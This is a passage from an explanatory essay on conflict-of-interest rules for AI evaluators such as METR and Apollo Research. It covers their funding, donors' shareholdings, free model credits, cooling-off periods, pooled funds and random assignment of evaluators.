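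## Which conflict-of-interest rules does this work need?

An evaluator that isolates its test network and buys insurance can still reach a biased conclusion. The new state laws hardly cover donors and require no audits before 2028, so for now evaluators and funders mostly write their own conflict-of-interest rules.

### Fees or donations

METR is funded by donations, while Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users, charges developers for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists four clauses of the organisation's internal policy, three of which deal with money.

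| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Takes none | Generally asks for a fair market fee |
| Pay that depends on the result | Cannot arise without fees | Refuses it |
| Other money from developers | Says it has accepted none | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | Published clauses don't cover them |
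| Free model use | Accepts a significant amount | Published clauses don't cover it |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports | Keeps them out of that evaluation |

METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising. A developer that pays for a test usually has some say in what the evaluator tests, and no developer had much reason to pay for the METR trial that found AI tools slowed programmers down.

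Under METR's earlier rule on gifts from developers' employees, people with shares in the developers could have supplied nearly half its budget. METR now refuses gifts made "by or at the direction of" these employees, so an employee can't get round the ban by asking a donor-advised fund to send the money. The wording doesn't clearly cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund whose managers choose METR, and it doesn't mention former employees who kept their shares.

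METR generally refuses support from developers, and free credits are the main exception. METR has listed them among its own conflicting incentives, explaining that several developers give it free access for research even when it isn't evaluating their models. Withdrawing this access would therefore interrupt METR's other research too. METR has still criticised developers whose credits it uses, for example in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but nobody can know how it would have worded that review without the credits.

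Refusing fees also makes an evaluator depend more on rich donors. METR has to hire people developers also want, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies. Many donors who can afford to fund such salaries made some of their money in AI.

Apollo Research wants AI evaluation to develop like older, larger industries, in which clients pay for audits. It presents market fees as right for now and leaves room for other mechanisms once the field matures. An evaluator that works for free is in effect donating to the developer, while one funded by fees can keep operating if philanthropists lose interest. The ban on separate grants and investments also stops a developer from disguising a reward for a favourable report as a research grant.

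Apollo Research's ban on pay that depends on the outcome can't stop a developer from basing repeat business on the results. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for each of four tests a year. The fee for the current test doesn't depend on the result, but whether the developer buys another $2 million of tests might. Apollo's published clauses also set no limit on how much of its income may come from one developer. "Fair market value" is hard to establish when there are only a handful of sellers and not many more buyers.

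Neither funding model is clearly better for all work. METR's refusal of fees is the safer rule when an evaluator must judge whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, because the developer has so much to gain from leniency. Fees are less troubling for routine tests with agreed scoring. Having both kinds of evaluator also helps, because donors who fear AI and developers who sell it would push findings in opposite directions. If METR and Apollo Research tested the same AI model separately and agreed, readers could trust the result more than if the two evaluators had the same backers.

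### What the funders own and whom they know

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to the company's announcement. He therefore has, or at least had, a financial interest in a company that METR assesses. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs.

Tallinn told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in companies whose technology he fears because he hoped to promote safety from the inside, and that he doubted this had worked. He was glad that Anthropic cared about safety but saw that another developer would also spread the technology. His explanation makes greed an unlikely motive, but he still has a conflict of interest, because a person who invested to make a company safer may find it painful to hear that the company is dangerous.

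The fund asks several recommenders to rate applicants. Software combines their ratings into a suggested division of the money, and the donor, Tallinn, makes the final decision. This reduces the influence of any one recommender's friendships. It doesn't address the conflict created by Tallinn's shareholdings, because he can't recuse himself from decisions about his own money unless he lets someone else make them.

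Holden Karnofsky's ties were mainly personal. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and was running it in 2017 when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then still a nonprofit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

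The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei became its president. In an October 2023 essay on developers' safety policies, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Daniela Amodei and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had stepped back from running Open Philanthropy earlier that year, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, another senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff, worked on its AI grants and sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024.

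Karnofsky gave the funder's general reply in a 2016 essay on risky grants. He wrote that the funder did not put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because the people who know a field best tend to have friends and colleagues in it, and excluding them would lead to worse choices. This argument is reasonable for choosing among research ideas, where a bad choice mostly wastes money, but it is much weaker when a grantee may have to report that the company run by the grantmaker's wife has built something dangerous.

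In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, reportedly moved his Anthropic shares, then worth at least $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not profit from them personally. That removes the simplest motive for protecting the company, but the charitable money still grows when Anthropic does well.

None of these disclosures shows that a funder pressed a grantee to soften a finding, but all of them were voluntary. Readers can look for shares in a developer on an American private foundation's public tax return, which has to list its investments, but individual donors don't have to publish theirs. An evaluator could fill this gap by asking every large donor about its interests in developers and publishing the answers next to the donor's name.

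### One evaluator's budget

How much does a funder's investment matter to the evaluator it supports? Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million and gets $6 million of it from one foundation. The foundation has $900 million in assets, including $300 million in shares of a developer that the evaluator assesses. If the foundation gives away a fixed percentage of its assets each year, the share of the evaluator's budget that rests on the developer's value is:

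60% × 1/3 = 20%

If the developer became worthless, the foundation would have $600 million left, its grant would fall to $4 million, and the evaluator would lose a fifth of its budget. If the shares lost half their value, the evaluator would lose a tenth of its budget. An evaluator with several donors can do the same multiplication for each one and add the results.

A single report is unlikely to ruin a developer, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. If a harsh report lowered the developer's share price by 1 per cent, the evaluator's budget would fall by 0.2 per cent, or $20,000, which probably wouldn't tempt anyone to change a conclusion. The foundation, however, would lose $3 million, and it can decide next year whether to keep paying the evaluator $6 million. The evaluator therefore has more to fear from losing that funding than from a fall in the share price.

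The table applies the available rules to this evaluator. The last column shows how much of the evaluator's budget still depends on the developer's value.

| Rule | Conflict it addresses | Conflict that remains | Budget at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ties that readers don't know about | The ties themselves | 20% |
| Recusal of one person | That person's shares, family or past job | Pressure on everybody else | 20% |
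| Ban on staff owning shares | Staff who would lose money over a harsh report | The foundation's shares | 20% |
| Foundation sells its shares | The foundation's financial interest | Its friendships and opinions | 0% |
| Cooling-off period | Staff hoping to work for the developer soon | Jobs after the period ends | 20% |
| No payer above 25% | Dependence on one payer | Several payers with the same investments | 8% |
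| Several years' money in advance | Fear of a cut after a harsh report | The decision on renewal | 0% on the foundation's money until it runs out |
| Pooled fund | A payer's power over one evaluator | The power of whoever runs the pool | 3%, or 28% if the developer pays in |
| Third party assigns evaluators | A developer's freedom to pick a lenient one | The foundation's power, and the developer's control of access | 20% |

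Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, but it leaves the financial incentive in place and can even make advice more biased. In 2005 the researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advising strangers about coins is very different from assessing AI models, so the experiment is only a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem. Readers still need disclosure, because they can't take a conflict into account if they don't know about it.

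Recusal works when one person has the conflict and others can do the work without them. If the foundation's grants officer is married to the developer's president, a colleague can handle the evaluator's grant. But if the president's spouse runs the foundation, that colleague reports to the spouse and may guess which decision the spouse would prefer. A foundation also can't recuse itself from its own investments. The evaluator could stop assessing that developer, but if very few other groups can do the assessment, the public would lose more than it gained.

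To limit any one funder's share without shrinking its budget, an evaluator needs other donors. If it cuts the foundation's grant to 25 per cent of its budget and fills the gap with donors who own no AI shares, the part of its budget at stake falls from 20 to 8 per cent. If the new donors also keep a third of their wealth in the same developer, it stays at 20 per cent. If no new donors come forward, the evaluator has its other $4 million plus at most $1.3 million from the foundation, so its budget falls by almost half. International ethics rules for accountants are gentler. They treat it as a threat to independence if one listed client supplies more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees for two years running, and generally require the firm to resign if this lasts five years, which gives it time to find other clients.

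Paying this evaluator in advance would probably do the most good with the fewest drawbacks. The foundation could put three years' funding into an account and be able to recall it only for fraud or unsafe work. It would lose some ability to correct a grantee that performs badly, but the evaluator could publish a harsh report in the first year without worrying about funding for the second. The foundation should also let someone with no stake in the developer decide on renewal, and it should sell its own shares in the developer when it can.

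### Shares promised to charity

Shares that donors have promised to give away can still bias them, though donors often argue otherwise. A binding pledge removes much of the personal gain, but a donor who plans to spend the money on malaria nets, or on AI safety itself, may care more about that money than about money for personal use. A fall in the developer's value would then leave less for the causes the donor cares about most.

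Some Anthropic employees who hold shares say that the shares hardly affect their decisions and that the views of friends and colleagues influence them far more. Others reply that people can't observe their own biases well enough to know. Social pressure may be the stronger influence, but that doesn't justify ignoring shareholdings, which an evaluator can ban much more easily than friendships.

A rule should therefore treat pledged shares as shares until someone sells them. It should also cover options, which give a right to buy shares later. MIT (2017) includes stock options and warrants in its definition of equity for researchers, and a designated official, who in complex cases may be a department head or a dean, reviews what they disclose. An evaluator with thirty employees could instead give the job to a board member without ties to any developer, or to an outside lawyer. Apollo Research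 recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest, and a policy like this depends on the judgment of whoever decides who has one.

Former employees of a private company may have to wait for it to go public or arrange a sale before they can sell their shares, as Tech Policy Press points out. Banning assessors from holding shares would therefore exclude people who would gladly sell. A fairer rule would require them to sell at the first opportunity and recuse them from assessing any frontier developer until they do. The recusal has to cover competitors because someone with OpenAI shares could profit from a damaging report on Anthropic.

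### Free credits

An evaluator could pay for the models it uses. METR could easily have afforded the credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation, but a full year's use must cost far more, and paying for it would leave less money for researchers. Donors' money would also go to the developers being evaluated.

Paying would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators most need access to unreleased models, which nobody can buy and the developer could still withhold. A more useful step would be for developers to commit the credits for a fixed period, with no right to cancel them because of a finding. Evaluators could state in each report what the credits were worth, as METR did after the Hugging Face investigation. They could also do their unrelated research on models from several developers, or on open models run on their own machines, so that no single company can halt it.

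### The next job

A researcher who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing it now, even if they have never discussed a job with it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Someone who leaves a developer would wait before assessing it, since they might be judging their own or their friends' work. Someone who leaves an evaluator would wait before joining a company they had assessed. A twelve-month wait makes a job offer a poor reward for a particular report, because the developer's needs may have changed by then.

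A waiting period before evaluators' staff can join a developer is hard to enforce by contract. California courts generally won't enforce an agreement that stops an employee from taking another job, and the evaluator METR is based in Berkeley. A promise among developers not to hire evaluators' staff could break competition law. A statute could impose the waiting period, though California's legislators dropped one from their new law on auditors. Until then, evaluators can ask staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and take them off that developer's assessment the same day. Competitive salaries also help, though they don't match what a developer's shares might be worth.

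### Friends and shared beliefs

Rules about money don't cover bias that comes from an evaluator's beliefs. Believing that a developer's staff are the most responsible people in the industry can distort an assessment, and believing that AI will soon cause a catastrophe can distort it just as badly. Evaluators, funders and developers' safety staff often read the same writers and attend the same meetings, and many have worked together. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, used to work at Open Philanthropy. Forbidding such career moves would not be sensible in a field this small.

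A funder's rules can cover the closest relationships by requiring staff to stay out of decisions about a spouse, a partner, a recent former partner or a housemate. Grantmakers find such lists embarrassing to publish, and some prefer a phrase like "significant personal relationships". Such a vague phrase leaves the person with the conflict to decide whether it applies, when they are least able to judge. To avoid the embarrassment, a funder can publish a short rule and give its staff a detailed one.

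The problem of shared beliefs has to be addressed through the way evaluators work. Before a test begins, an evaluator can write down which results would count as dangerous and which as reassuring. It can invite a competent critic who expects the opposite result to look for faults in the design, then publish the critic's comments with the report. A funder that fears catastrophe can also fund a few groups that doubt it. These steps won't make anyone neutral, but they make it harder to change the standard after seeing the result.

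### Putting a third party in between

With a pooled fund, developers don't pay their evaluators directly. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed one in Tech Policy Press. Each leading company would contribute a small share of its investment in general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05 per cent of its capital spending. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Foundations could also contribute.

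An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would choose and pay the assessors. It would rotate them so that nobody assessed the same company for too long. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from Enron.

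Suppose the foundation in the example instead gives its $6 million to a pool of $60 million, which covers the evaluator's whole budget. If none of the other contributors has a stake in the developer, only 3 per cent of the evaluator's budget depends on the developer's value. If the developer itself pays a quarter of the pool, and its payment rises and falls with its value, that share is 28 per cent, which is more than the original 20 per cent. The evaluator is still freer than before, because neither the foundation nor the developer can cut its funding over one report.

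The people who run the pool have that power instead. If they dislike an evaluator or share a mistaken view of the risks, the evaluator may have no other funder to turn to. Splitting the money equally between two separate committees would give it a second chance. Companies could also leave a voluntary pool after a bad year, so they would need to commit contributions well in advance, or a law would have to make contributions compulsory.

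A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, even if somebody else pays. To prevent this, a public body or the pool could draw an evaluator at random from an approved list and allow the developer to object only for a stated reason, such as a security lapse. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of a set of reforms that made pollution auditors more honest.

Random assignment needs a long enough list of evaluators. If only three groups can test a model for help with biological weapons, a developer will meet each of them every few years and can win favour with all three. Developers also say, with reason, that they have to trust an evaluator with their secrets. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access after working with it for some time, and wouldn't readily give the same access to a randomly assigned stranger. Assignment therefore suits tests that use only a model's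 answers better than work deep inside a developer, at least until someone accredits evaluators' security.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the American nonprofit that oversees auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body could check whether disclosures are true, which readers can't do. Staff from METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and SaferAI helped write the proposal, so people at several evaluators are willing to be supervised more closely. These evaluators would also gain work if audits became normal, which is a reason for readers to be cautious about their enthusiasm for auditing.

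### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The people who best understand how developers train and protect models have mostly worked for developers. Many still own shares, and many have friends there. METR argues that it needs people who might otherwise work for those companies in order to judge their increasingly complex safety arguments. A rule against every tie would replace these experts with people who have no conflicts but can't tell when a developer is fooling them, which also helps a developer with something to hide.

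The objection is a good reason to reject a blanket ban, but not rules aimed at particular ties. Suppose an evaluator has 20 researchers, including four former employees from each of three developers, and nobody worked at more than one. A ban on all former employees would leave eight people. A rule that barred people only from assessing their own former employer would leave 16 for any one assessment. The other four could still explain to colleagues how the company's systems work, as long as they had no part in the conclusions.

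The rule on shares should be stricter than the rule on past jobs, because people who sell their shares may lose money but keep their knowledge. Some good candidates will refuse to sell, particularly if they expect the shares to multiply in value or would face a large tax bill. American federal officials who have to sell investments to avoid a conflict can often postpone the tax, and Congress could extend that to people who join accredited evaluators. Donors could also pay a joining bonus to people who give up valuable stock options, although this would make evaluators still more expensive to run.

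In some specialities, even narrow rules may exclude everyone. For example, there might be only five people who can judge a certain biological test, and all of them might advise developers. The US Food and Drug Administration faces this problem on its expert committees. It can let someone with a conflict take part if the need for their expertise outweighs the risk, and it discloses the waiver. An evaluator could do the same, provided that someone other than the team leader grants the waiver and the report discloses the conflict. Readers could then see whether every assessment needed a waiver.

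The Gujarat trial also weakens the objection, because better rules there did not require finding better people. AI evaluators could begin with the rules that exclude nobody, such as advance funding, committed credits, disclosure of donors' shares and a neutral decision on renewal. Waiting periods and bans on owning shares will exclude some candidates, and they matter most for the few people who write the final verdict on a dangerous model.
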